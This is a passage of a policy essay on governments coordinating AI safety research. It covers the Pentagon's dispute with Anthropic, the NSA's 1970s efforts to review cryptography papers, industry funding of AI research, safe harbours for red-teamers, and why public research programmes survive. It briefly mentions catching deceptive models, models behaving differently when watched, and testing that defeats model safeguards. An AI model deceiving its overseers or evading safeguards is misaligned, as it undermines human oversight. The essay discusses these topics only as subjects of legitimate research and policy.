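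Anthropic challenged both decisions. In August a federal court in California struck down one as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains that the second ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government.

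Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

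The dispute does not show that Anthropic is unwilling to do safety research with governments. It signed the White House Accord four days after losing in Washington, and in October it promised model credits to Britain's new biosecurity laboratory. There is also no sign that Anthropic had refused a Defense Department request for research.

The dispute shows that officials can punish a company in one relationship for what it refused in another. The Washington court's reasoning could also make companies warier of research. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that its motives did not matter. It was enough that the company built restrictions into Claude and could influence the model through training and updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Much alignment research aims to make models refuse harmful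 tasks reliably. After this ruling, a company that shows officials how well its restrictions work may be providing evidence that a future customer could use against it.

A government could reduce this risk by keeping the agencies that do research with AI companies separate from those that buy from them. AISI and the American centre both sit outside their countries' defence ministries, but that separation offers less protection when the White House can remove the American centre's director within days.

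### Do the companies need anyone's permission?

Sceptics reply that companies asking governments to coordinate them could start coordinating on their own. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the laboratories "could choose to stop". Anthropic's record gives the sceptics some support, since METR found that the company's research was accelerating in the same months that Amodei called for the industry to slow down.

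Companies usually cite competition as their reason for refusing to cooperate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers can each race or slow down. If both race, each gets a benefit of 4, after allowing for the risk of an accident. If both slow down, each gets 6. If only one slows down, it gets 1 because it loses customers and staff, while the other gets 8. Each developer therefore does better by racing, whether the other slows down (8 instead of 6) or races (4 instead of 1). They both race and get 4, although both would prefer 6.

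The answer holds only if falling behind is as damaging as the example assumes. A developer with a long lead could slow down for a month and lose little. Competition is also a much weaker excuse for withholding safety research than for refusing to pause. A company that publishes a way to catch a deceptive model may lose a small advantage, but it does not fall behind as it would by pausing, and like Boeing or Airbus, it gains when its competitors avoid accidents. The sceptics are mostly right about sharing, since the jailbreak framework and the tests of 2025 needed neither a subsidy nor a new law.

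The companies have the better argument on slowing down, at least for anything longer than a short pause. Each developer would have to believe that the other had slowed down, and signing a contract to do so would expose them to antitrust suits. Embedded evaluators could help by confirming how fast each company was moving. But they would need to see, and to some extent reveal, what was driving each company's progress, and Anthropic has so far kept that information out of METR's published report.

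## Why do academics and independent researchers object?

Academics fear that coordination will let somebody else make their work secret or decide what they work on, whereas companies resist it mainly because it might expose their secrets. Academics build their careers by publishing, and nobody else can check or use a result they keep secret. Between 1977 and 1981, American mathematicians and computer scientists fought with an intelligence agency over these issues in cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes. The dispute is the fullest precedent for officials asking to read academic papers before publication.

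### The dispute over codes

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign governments' communications and protects America's own. Until the mid-1970s it had little competition from American universities. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap. According to an internal NSA history quoted in Stanford's alumni magazine (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014), the agency regarded the technique as classified, although it accepted that the two men had not seen any secret material.

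In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, warning that publishing research on cryptography might break the laws on exporting weapons. The IEEE had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium on cryptography. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from the journal *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who became the agency's director that summer, denied any campaign against academics, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

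Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer for advice. The lawyer thought publication was legal and said the university would defend Hellman in court, but added that if he lost, "we can't go to jail for you". He also advised against letting two graduate students present their papers, because Stanford did not employ them and might struggle to justify paying their legal bills. The students wanted to speak anyway, but after talking to their families, they stood on the stage while Hellman spoke for them. The government took no action.

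The government did order some inventors to keep their work secret. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device by George Davida, one of its computer scientists. Six months later, at the NSA's request, the Patent Office ordered Davida to keep the invention secret or risk a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, notes that the office did not say why it issued the order, how long it would last or whether Davida could appeal. Inventors in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler.

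After protests and press coverage, the Patent Office lifted the Davida order in June 1978 and the scrambler order in October. Inman called the Davida order a bureaucratic error, since the material had already appeared in print. He had approved the scrambler order himself because his reviewers disagreed about it, and he thought doubtful cases should be decided in favour of national security.

In April 1977 two NSA officials also told the National Science Foundation (NSF) that a presidential directive gave their agency control over all work on cryptography. Two years earlier, the NSF's lawyers had looked for a law granting the NSA such control and found none. The NSF agreed to send the agency grant proposals for comment, but one NSF programme director refused to accept secret reviews, in which the NSA would advise rejecting a project without saying why.

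In August 1980 the NSF told Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the widely used RSA cipher, that it would not fund parts of his latest proposal. Inman telephoned him the next day and said the NSA wanted to fund that work instead. Adleman refused. He feared that the agency might classify his results and cut off his money if he objected, and he called the arrangement "a very frightening collusion between agencies". The NSF approved his grant that December. Its terms required him to report any result that might need classifying and wait up to 60 days to publish while officials decided. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) objected to the same wording in a grant for Adleman's colleague Ronald Rivest, and negotiated a version it could accept.

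### From a failed bill to a voluntary system

Inman's advisers had given him a choice between doing nothing, seeking a new law and asking for voluntary cooperation. He seems to have tried the law first. He wanted powers like those in the Atomic Energy Act, which lets the government classify nuclear information even when private citizens produce it. But Congress and the Carter administration wanted to loosen the Pentagon's controls, and the NSA's own history describes his bill as "dead on arrival". The Justice Department had also advised in May 1978 that the export rules were unconstitutional where they stopped private scientists from disclosing cryptographic ideas, but that requiring scientists to submit papers for review might be lawful if the rules were precise and the procedure fair.

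In October 1978 Inman gave *Science* the first press interview by an NSA director and asked for a "dialogue" with academics. He repeated the appeal in a speech three months later. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, responded by setting up the Public Cryptography Study Group with NSF funding. The group first met in March 1980. Its nine members included Davida, several mathematicians and computer scientists, and the NSA's general counsel.

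The members had no security clearance, so they could not verify the NSA's claim that open research could do harm, and they agreed to accept it provisionally. Cipher Deavours, a mathematician who observed one meeting, complained that few of the members knew any cryptology and that some had worked as consultants for the NSA.

The group considered prepublication review, in which officials read research before it appears and can ask for or order changes, but it rejected a compulsory system. An early draft let a committee advise the government to try to block a paper, but the final proposal dropped this. Authors would send a manuscript to the NSA when they sent it to a journal, and the agency would return it promptly, explaining any changes it wanted as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the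 president's science adviser. Submitting a paper was voluntary, as was following the committee's advice.

Davida, the only dissenter, argued that officials could not reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied to real codes. He also expected a voluntary system to be a first step towards a compulsory one, and thought the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that the country needed controls.

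### Why asking worked better than ordering

By 1982 authors had sent about 46 papers through the system. The NSA objected to two and settled both to everyone's satisfaction, according to Wallerstein. The field produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 was a respectable share for such a new scheme. Nobody seems to have counted the papers authors chose not to send, so the compliance rate is unknown.

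The system placed very little burden on researchers. The NSA read a paper while the journal was reviewing it, so participants lost no time, and they kept the final decision. MIT was already sending the agency its cryptography papers. Orders, by contrast, gave researchers a grievance that newspapers readily printed, and Hellman recalled that the press sided with the academics. A ban would also have been hard to enforce, because researchers could give a hundred talks about a result before submitting it to a journal. Inman told Congress he did not think any such arrangement could work unless the researchers agreed to it.

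The researchers still faced some pressure, because the export rules remained vague and Inman openly wanted stronger powers. A few mathematicians resented even a polite request. Landau, in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, compared the request with the controls that physicists had faced at Los Alamos and biologists had faced under the recombinant DNA guidelines.

It is also unclear whether the reviews made anyone safer. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. Inman later said that less foreign traffic became unreadable than the agency had predicted because the new codes spread more slowly than he expected, not because of the reviews. The system lasted about a decade and then "fell apart", in his words, as businesses found more uses for cryptography. By 2014 his priority had changed, and he told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he faced the decision again, he would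 ask how quickly the new codes could protect companies' and the government's information. The same concern applies to AI, since delaying a paper on how to catch a misbehaving agent would leave other developers without the method.

The NSA also influenced the field less openly, and in one case this damaged its credibility. In the 1970s IBM designed a cipher that the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, adopted as a national standard. The NSA tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Removing eight bits left attackers with 1/256 as many keys to try. In 1979 Inman publicly called the claim that the agency had tampered with the standard "totally false". Declassified documents later showed that this was misleading at best. The American government's AI testing centre is part of NIST, so researchers who remember the episode have some reason to ask who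 else influences its tests.

Wallerstein doubted that the voluntary system would suit other fields. Cryptography had a few dozen active researchers, most of whom knew each other. The NSA understood the work as well as they did, and dangerous papers were rare. AI researchers publish far too many papers for an office to read. They published about 50,000 at just ten AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, an average of roughly 2,000 a year. If prepublication review has a place in AI, it is for a short list of subjects, such as biological weapons, where officials know things that researchers do not.

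### Political control of the agenda

Researchers have a recent example of a government changing the terms of a programme that scientists had already joined. In March 2025 NIST sent members of its AI safety consortium a new agreement. According to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a reprint of a Wired report, NIST had deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. It had also dropped work on labelling artificial content and tracing where content came from, and instead asked members to prioritise reducing "ideological bias".

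It is unclear whether NIST replied to the report at the time, but it did explain a related decision in May 2026, when it removed "safety" from the consortium's name. It said the new name reflects "newly expanded goals", including innovation and the adoption of AI (The National, 2026). NIST also cited a 2025 executive order and the AI Action Plan, in effect attributing the change to new instructions from a new administration.

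Some of the work that the deleted words described continued after the wording changed. ANSI (2026), the private body that coordinates American standards, lists a task group on the effects of bias among the renamed consortium's groups, along with others on evaluation methods and on chemical and biological security. A researcher could probably continue much the same project under a new label. But existing members had to sign an amendment to stay in the consortium, and a scientist who has seen the vocabulary change twice in 15 months will hesitate to build a five-year project on it.

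Open calls with published criteria partly address this objection, because applicants can see what the funder wants and complain if it funds something else. Outside reviewers, such as those at Britain's Alignment Project, also help. A minister can still choose the subject of the call, but a grant contract can at least fix the terms until the project ends, so that a new government can change only later rounds.

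The cryptography dispute suggests two further protections. The first is to put objections on record. The NSF refused to accept secret objections, so anyone who wanted to stop a project had to put the reasons in a file, and it sent applicants copies of their reviews on request. The second is to have more than one funder. Adleman could turn down the NSA because he could turn to the NSF instead. A researcher with only one possible funder has no such choice, so several modest programmes in different agencies may protect independence better than a single large one, even if they are less tidy.

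Officials are also not very good at predicting which research will matter. The NSA reviewed and approved the grant that Rivest later used to develop RSA. According to the agency's internal history, he had described the project so generally that the NSA "did not spot the threat". If experts in cryptography could not tell where a proposal in their own field would lead, an AI ministry should be modest about its ability to steer basic research.

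### Company money and credits

Researchers who accept money from AI companies may come to study what the companies find convenient. The amount of company funding is fairly well documented, but there is much less evidence about its effects. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, searched the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022 for companies that had funded the work. The share of papers with company funding rose from 0.6 per cent in 1998 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, public bodies and non-profits funded about half of all papers, roughly five times as many as companies did.

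Company-funded papers had influence out of proportion to their number. Of those published between 2018 and 2022, 12 per cent were highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of unfunded papers. Company-funded papers also cited one another slightly more often than other papers did, and relied more on recent work.

These figures do not show that companies distort research. A company may simply pick researchers who were already successful, or pay for experiments that nobody else can afford. The sample also leaves out NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, because the database did not contain it, and it ends just as the language model boom began. But acknowledgements reveal only some ties, since they omit consulting fees, past jobs and anything an author forgot to mention. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier study that looked for financial ties of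 any kind and found them for at least one author on 59 per cent of papers about AI's ethical and social effects in leading journals.

Authors often fail to mention such ties. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) examined prominent papers on social media, a different field that involves some of the same companies. Half the papers had discernible ties to industry, but only a fifth of all the papers disclosed any, which leaves about 30 in every 100 with undisclosed ties. The researchers checked each tie by hand in a fairly small set of papers, so the result is probably accurate for those papers but may not hold for AI research.

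Disclosure rules usually focus on cash, which suits AI research poorly because companies can also support it with computing credits and early access to models. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) observes that scientists differ over whether to declare past funding, collaboration or special access to a company's data. Credits and early access should be treated as potential conflicts too. Suppose a university team has $50,000 in cash and $200,000 in credits for one company's models. Four-fifths of its resources depend on the company renewing those credits, so even without a threat, the team will hesitate to run a study that might annoy the person who decides on the renewal.

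The simplest remedy is for companies to pay into a fund and let others choose the projects, as the sponsors of the Health Effects Institute do. Researchers should also declare in every paper what credits and access they received, what these are worth, and who can withdraw them. Universities could require this now, without a new law.

Public computing goes further because it gives researchers an alternative to company credits. Examples include Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, which opened fully in 2025, and the pilot of America's National AI Research Resource. Companies supply some of the American pilot's capacity, so a researcher can apply to a public body and still end up on a company's cloud. Scientists rather than officials should decide who gets time on these machines, because otherwise ministers will take over the influence that companies now have.

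Researchers using a public computer can run only the models they can obtain. That is enough for much work on methods, because the best freely downloadable models are only months behind the closed ones. But researchers who want to examine an unreleased model from OpenAI or Google need access on terms agreed with the company.

### The right to publish

Researchers today are more likely to lose the right to publish through a contract than through a secrecy order. The earlier dispute did not settle the matter even for cryptographers. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) found that review clauses in research contracts and grants continued to cause conflict between academics and the government. AI researchers may also face contract terms set by companies that fund their work or run their laboratories.

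Although Inman wanted more power, he proposed some sensible limits in a 1979 speech. He said that any restriction should cover only a small core of information likely to do discernible harm, and that the rules should be as clear as secrecy permits. The government should have to prove its case, get a court's approval, and compensate anyone who loses money. A modern research contract could adopt nearly all of these limits. It would give the researcher a right to publish and list the few subjects on which a funder may ask for a delay.

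A 60-day review delay was tolerable in 1980, when a journal might take a year to print a paper, but in AI a doctoral student could lose credit for a discovery in that time. Reviewing a paper while the conference reviews it would prevent most of that loss, and a rule that papers are approved unless the office objects within 60 days would stop a busy office from taking 90.

Restrictions also need an end date, because officials rarely go back to remove them. Inman told Congress in 1980 that the NSA had recently cancelled 62 secrecy orders on inventions in a single year after a review. The congressional committee that investigated the matter found that six of the seven orders still in force covered inventions more than 40 years old.

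### Legal protection for independent testing

A company can close the account of a researcher who tests its model without an invitation, and might sue. Companies' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, which safety testers have to make. Unlike Hellman, who had Stanford's lawyer, an independent researcher may have no legal help.

As a remedy, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that companies promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow the rules for reporting flaws. Companies would also promise not to suspend these people's accounts, or at least to offer an independent appeal. The second promise probably matters more from day to day, because a lawsuit is unlikely and a closed account ends a project immediately.

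American law partly protects people who test AI systems. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal law against hacking. That policy does not bind companies, and it is less clear whether it covers someone who tests whether a chatbot discriminates or gives dangerous medical advice. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to exempt AI testing from the copyright rule against breaking digital locks. Officials reasoned that the main obstacle was the companies' control of their own platforms, which the exemption would not have changed.

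A legislature could write the protection into law, with conditions. Testers would have to use their own accounts, leave other people's data alone and tell the company before they told the public. They should not be allowed to publish working instructions for a weapon just because a model produced them. A government that does not want to legislate could ask companies to promise the same protection when it buys AI services or signs a testing agreement. Either approach would place little burden on the companies and produce research that no official had to choose or pay for.

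### Present harms

Some researchers object that "AI safety" programmes fund work on future catastrophes while neglecting people whom AI already harms, for instance through biased hiring software. They can point to Britain, which set aside bias and disinformation when it renamed its institute (Fortune, 2025), and to the United States, where NIST dropped "fairness" from its agreement within weeks.

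A programme on severe harm can reasonably have a narrow remit, because one that tried to address every complaint about AI would handle most of them badly. The objection is stronger when a safety programme takes money from existing work on discrimination, or when ministers treat safety research as a substitute for that work. Giving each its own budget and reviewers would answer the objection. It would also make cuts visible, because ministers would have to reduce a named fund instead of quietly changing a definition.

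The two kinds of research can use the same methods. To find out whether a model treats people differently by nationality, a researcher changes that one detail in a question and compares the answers. The same procedure can show whether a model behaves differently when there are signs that it is being watched. A funder could therefore invite proposals on a method, such as measuring inconsistent behaviour, and let applicants decide which harm to study with it.

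### Talent leaving the universities

Government institutes also compete with universities for staff. Gnewuch and Ruas cite a study that found a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions had moved to industry. AISI hires from the same small group. Each person it hires from a university may do excellent research, but will probably teach fewer future researchers.

The loss is smaller if the person would otherwise have gone to a company, and a former academic at AISI can at least work on questions of public interest. There seem to be no good figures on where such people would have gone. Joint posts, in which a researcher spends part of the week at an institute and keeps a university chair, would reduce the conflict. Longer grants would help more, because a doctorate takes three or four years in Britain and often longer in America, and a university cannot responsibly admit a student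 on a six-month grant.

### What the number of applications shows

Despite these objections, many academics want the money. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, which suggests that researchers do not broadly reject state coordination, but this is only limited evidence that they approve of it. The first form was short, and some applicants probably sent the same idea to several funders. Some applicants worked for companies or non-profits rather than in academia. The total also leaves out anyone who did not apply because they disliked the terms.

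People who apply may still have doubts about the terms. The Alignment Project's applicants, for example, showed theirs by asking about deadlines and publication. In 1980, Adleman refused one agency's money for research after applying to another government agency for a grant to do the same work, and he easily explained the difference between the two.

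## What keeps a public research programme alive?

Researchers who want a grant from the Alignment Project will not necessarily defend the fund if ministers propose to close it. Political scientists have long tried to explain why some public programmes have loyal defenders while others, just as useful, have none. They mostly point to who gains from a programme, how much each of them gains, and what those people have already staked on its survival, rather than to the quality of its work.

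### Why small groups organise

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) concluded that members of large groups usually won't contribute to pursuing a shared interest unless something compels them or rewards them individually. According to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, his argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

As an invented example, suppose a government wants to end a research programme that costs £30m a year and gives ten laboratories £3m each. The research is worth £300m a year to the public, or £5 to each of 60 million people. A campaign to save the programme would cost £100,000 and raise its chance of survival by 10 percentage points. The campaign is worth £300,000 in expected funding to each laboratory, so any one of them would gain even if it paid for the whole campaign. It is worth only 50p to each member of the public. The laboratories therefore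 have a reason to campaign and members of the public do not, even though the public as a whole has ten times as much at stake.

A group can get round the problem by offering members something that non-members cannot have, which Olson called a selective incentive. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson 1993) gives the example of AARP, the American association for retired people, which sold health insurance to its members and grew into a lobby for the elderly unmatched in any other country.

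Large groups do sometimes organise without such rewards. The sociologist Pamela Oliver, in *Paradox of Group Size*, notes that women and African Americans have built much larger movements in the United States than Armenian Americans or paraplegics have. A large group contains more people who care enough to contribute, and a campaign may need only a few of them. If one person in 100,000 would give £200 to save the invented programme out of conviction, a country of 60 million has 600 such people, and their £120,000 would cover the campaign, though somebody would still have to find them and ask. Olson's theory therefore helps explain why a programme's natural supporters stay silent, but it does not prove that they must.

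### Who pays and who gains

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies into a grid by whether a few people or many bear the costs, and whether a few or many receive the benefits. The grid comes from the last chapter of a 1980 book, *The Politics of Regulation*, which grew out of a project in the late 1970s. Wilson sent students to study how regulatory agencies worked, partly because he doubted economists' theories that industries "capture" their regulators, or bend them to the industries' own interests. Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation* describes the project. The examples in this version of the grid come from Stanford's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

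| | A few gain | Many gain |
|---|---|---|
| A few pay | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight, as over telecommunications | Entrepreneurial politics: someone has to rouse the public against an organised minority, as in closing loopholes |
| Many pay | Client politics: a small group gets its way with little opposition, as with spending on rivers and harbours | Majoritarian politics: parties and public opinion decide, as with increases in welfare |

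If taxpayers fund AI safety research, the cost is spread across many people. AISI's £66m a year comes to just under £1 for each person in Britain. The main benefit, a smaller chance of disaster, is also spread across everyone, so the programme falls into the majoritarian category, with no organised opponents or supporters.

If AI companies fund the programme through a levy, it moves to the entrepreneurial box. Raising the same £66m from six companies would cost them £11m each, enough to justify hiring lobbyists. The public would still gain, but a politician or campaigner would have to keep people interested in the subject for longer than the companies were.

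Neither placement includes the researchers, who gain a great deal from grants. Including them makes the tax-funded programme look more like client politics and the levy more like a conflict between interest groups. The researchers who receive grants are therefore a programme's most likely defenders, but critics can also say that the programme exists to benefit those researchers.

*Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) explains that Wilson's grid classifies changes in policy, so founding a programme and closing it can involve different politics. Closing the tax-funded programme would save each person about £1, while a small group of researchers would lose their jobs, so the people who want the cut now need the determined campaigner. This helps explain why governments find it easier to start programmes than to stop them.

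The grid is better for raising questions than for making firm predictions, because its results depend so much on which gains and losses one counts. It also grew out of nine case studies of regulation, not research funding, and DeLong notes in *Models of Regulation* that Wilson admitted he had not chosen the agencies in any particular way.

### How programmes create their own defenders

A programme that lacks defenders at first may acquire them later, which Pierson calls policy feedback. After the American Civil War, veterans organised to demand better pensions once Congress had begun making them more generous. The American Farm Bureau, which became one of the strongest lobbies in Washington, grew out of government help for farmers, and Olson even said that the government had created it.

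New policies can create opponents in the same way. American safety and environmental rules of the early 1970s applied to many industries at once, so companies that had never worked together formed or revived joint lobbies such as the Business Roundtable.

A policy is best protected when people have arranged their lives around it. American workers' contributions pay the pensions of people who have already retired. Under a switch to private saving, workers would have to keep paying for today's pensioners while also saving for their own retirement. Pierson argues that this double payment made privatisation unthinkable for President Reagan. Britain's earnings-related scheme was less mature, and Margaret Thatcher moved a good deal of retirement saving into private hands.

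Eric Patashnik tested a similar idea in *Reforms at Risk* (2008), which followed American reforms for years after Congress passed them. The 1978 deregulation of airlines lasted because new airlines entered the market and old ones rebuilt their networks around hub airports, so few companies wanted the old rules back. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks in return for lower rates, but hardly anyone had a stake in keeping the tax code simple, and Congress soon began adding breaks again.

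A team that receives a six-month grant for its existing staff has little to lose if the programme ends, so it will defend the programme only weakly. A university that has admitted doctoral students and built a laboratory has much more to lose, as does a company that has made a publicly funded test part of its own release process. SEMATECH's member firms, which had lent it their engineers and paid it dues for years, kept it going after the federal money stopped.

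There are two reasons for caution. Investment protects bad programmes as well as good ones. Pierson also warned that although examples of feedback are easy to find, nobody had established how common it is or when to expect it. The three American cases below have the same weakness, but two of them are useful to compare because both agencies faced the same Congress in the same year.

### The agency that offended the surgeons

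Congress created the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR) in 1989 to find out which medical treatments work and to write guidelines for doctors. By fiscal 1995 its budget had reached $162m. In December 1994 the agency published a guideline on low back pain, which said there was no good evidence for spinal fusion, an operation that joins vertebrae.

Back surgeons were the kind of group Olson had in mind. There were few of them, and each could lose a lot of work if doctors and insurers followed the guideline. They lobbied the House subcommittee that set the agency's budget, and one of them, Neil Kahanovitz, knew someone on its staff. Representative Henry Bonilla told the agency's head that so many surgeons now believed the study was biased that the bias "may as well be real". Patients who might avoid a pointless operation probably had more at stake in total, but most of them didn't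 know they were in that group.

The surgeons were only one of the agency's problems. Ginieczki (2010), in *Are Appropriators Actually Authorizers in Sheep’s Clothing?*, reports that it had supplied data and cost estimates for President Clinton's failed health plan, which made it a target when Republicans took control of Congress in January 1995. Many other doctors also disliked the guidelines, which they called "cook book" medicine. (Ginieczki spent 14 years at the agency and handled its relations with Congress, so the account is well informed but not neutral.)

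An amendment to remove all the agency's funding failed, but the House cut the agency's budget to $65m. Senior members of both parties had already agreed privately to accept a higher figure from the Senate, and the agency received $125m for fiscal 1996, 23 per cent less than the year before. Ginieczki puts the fall at about 21 per cent.

The deal between senior members saved the agency in 1995, before it made the two concessions that people often credit for its survival. It abandoned the guidelines in 1996, after the vote, because the subcommittee had urged it to and it feared further cuts. Congress renamed it the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) in December 1999. The concessions helped the agency to recover. Gray, Gusmano and Collins (2003), in *AHCPR and the changing politics of health services research*, record that Congress approved the renamed agency with overwhelming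 support.

The agency also had better luck. Its new director, John Eisenberg, was a friend of the influential senator Bill Frist. In November 1999 the Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and Congress wanted somebody to study the problem. By fiscal 2002 the agency's budget was $298.73m, according to AHRQ, about 2.4 times its 1996 budget.

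### The office nobody needed to save

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) advised Congress on science and technology from 1972. It set out options without recommending any, and a board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans supervised it. It produced about 750 publications. The office closed on 29 September 1995, according to Princeton, which hosts an archive of its publications.

Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) argues that neutrality left OTA with few enemies but no constituency. Its enemies included Senator Jesse Helms, who in 1988 accused it of being "obsessed" with discrediting President Reagan's missile defence plan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. But OTA's critics in 1995 mostly called it slow or redundant, and several praised its work while voting to end it.

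Closing the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) saved very little. According to AIP's *On the Edge* (1995), OTA had 190 employees and a budget of $21.97m. Congress was spending $2.4bn a year on itself, and its leaders wanted to cut $200m. OTA accounted for 0.9 per cent of the spending and could supply 11 per cent of the cut. Closing it appealed to Congress because members could claim to have abolished a whole agency, starting with one of their own. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment* quotes the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, as saying that OTA did "good work and useful work" but that closing it would make other cuts easier. Bimber (1998), in *The Death of an Agency*, calls the closure "budget symbolism" and says Congress chose OTA for its tiny budget, low visibility and "absent constituency".

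Staff on the committees that ordered OTA's reports read them closely, but most other members' offices paid much less attention, according to a former insider interviewed in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*. Blair (2013), in *Closing OTA*, also blames the closure on limited support among ordinary members. When the Republicans won both chambers in November 1994, the committees got new chairmen, and OTA presumably lost many of its main users at once, along with the political protection they had provided.

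Slowness also hurt OTA, since some studies took 18 months or more. *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* reports the agency's defence that its researchers gave committees interim findings when asked. A faster OTA might have had more supporters, so its lack of a constituency may have been partly a result of how it worked.

Representative Amo Houghton tried to save the Office of Technology Assessment's function by moving it to the Congressional Research Service, with 50 fewer jobs and a budget of about $15m. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that the merger would harm the research service, and the plan failed. Small agencies with related work were potential allies, but they were competing for the same shrinking budget.

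A founding law is a poor guarantee of survival for a research programme that needs new funding every year. In the US, Congress authorises a body in one law and appropriates its money each year in another. OTA still exists in law, but Congress no longer funds it. In 2019 the House voted to give it $6m, but the final budget included nothing for it. Congress kept funding AHCPR after its authorisation expired in the mid-1990s, and reauthorised it in 1999.

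AHCPR survived and OTA did not, even though AHCPR had more dangerous enemies and closing it would have saved far more money, since its budget was more than seven times as large. One difference is that AHCPR paid outside researchers through grants, while OTA mainly employed its own staff and contractors. That difference fits Pierson's and Patashnik's accounts, but AHCPR also had well-placed allies in both parties and was not funded from the budget that Congress most wanted to be seen cutting. Two cases are not enough to tell which of these differences mattered most.

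### The campaign for cancer research

Mary Lasker, a philanthropist whose husband, Albert, had made his fortune in advertising, built a constituency for cancer research decades before that constituency won its greatest victory. In the 1940s the Laskers helped turn the American Cancer Society into a powerful fund-raising body, and she then spent years persuading Congress to increase funding for medical research.

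In December 1969 a committee of Lasker's allies bought full-page newspaper advertisements telling President Nixon that he could cure cancer. The Senate then set up a panel of scientists and prominent lay people, including several of her friends, which called for a national programme. In April 1971 the advice columnist Ann Landers asked her readers to write to their senators in support of the bill, and they sent hundreds of thousands of letters. Nixon signed the National Cancer Act on 23 December.

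The Act authorised $1.59bn over three years: $400m, $500m and then $600m for research, and a further $90m for cancer control, meaning the use of existing knowledge to prevent and treat the disease. Congress appropriated somewhat less than this, but the National Cancer Institute's budget still more than doubled, from about $230m in fiscal 1971 to about $550m in fiscal 1974.

Lasker had solved Olson's problem by combining groups with different strengths. Cancer patients and their families were numerous, and each had a great deal at stake. Donors paid to organise them. Scientists stood to gain grants, and could tell Congress that the money would be well spent. Each taxpayer paid only a little, and no industry expected to lose from a cure.

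The main resistance came from other scientists. Lasker's side wanted a separate cancer agency, and many biologists feared it would take money and talent from the rest of medical research. The compromise kept the National Cancer Institute within the National Institutes of Health but had the president appoint its director and receive its budget request directly.

A programme to prevent disasters can copy only part of this. People with cancer and their families know about the illness, but someone who escapes an AI accident because a researcher found a flaw in time will never know it, like the back patients who avoided an unnecessary operation. Preventive research therefore needs defenders who benefit from it in ways they can see, such as engineers who use its tools or local officials who would have to deal with an accident.

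### What the defenders change

A public programme can lose control of some of its work to the defenders it recruits, as Philip Selznick described in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal body founded in 1933, built dams and sold electricity across a large part of the American South, and private power companies fought it bitterly. To win local support, it let the region's agricultural colleges run most of its farm programme. The colleges worked closely with the Farm Bureau, which mainly represented better-off farmers.

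The colleges and their allies defended TVA in return, but they also changed it. TVA's farm staff sided with the colleges against other federal agencies, including one that helped poor farmers. TVA also largely gave up its policy of buying a wide strip of land around its reservoirs for public use, which suited local landowners.

Selznick called this co-optation, meaning that an organisation brings outsiders into its decisions to ward off a threat. In one form, it gives people seats on committees with little power, which makes it look open. In the other, it quietly shares real power with a group strong enough to hurt it, as TVA did with the colleges. This second form changes policy, but outsiders may not notice because it is informal. Selznick may have blamed the colleges for too much, since one of TVA's three original directors, Harcourt Morgan, had run the University of Tennessee and already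 shared their views.

AHRQ had a similar experience with the congressional subcommittees that funded it. In 1998 John Porter, who chaired one of them, asked Eisenberg how many people's lives the agency's research had improved. Its staff began calling this "the Porter Question" and planned their research around it, and grant applicants had to explain how they would put their results to use. According to Ginieczki, the agency gave up some independence in exchange for a larger budget and the subcommittees' protection.

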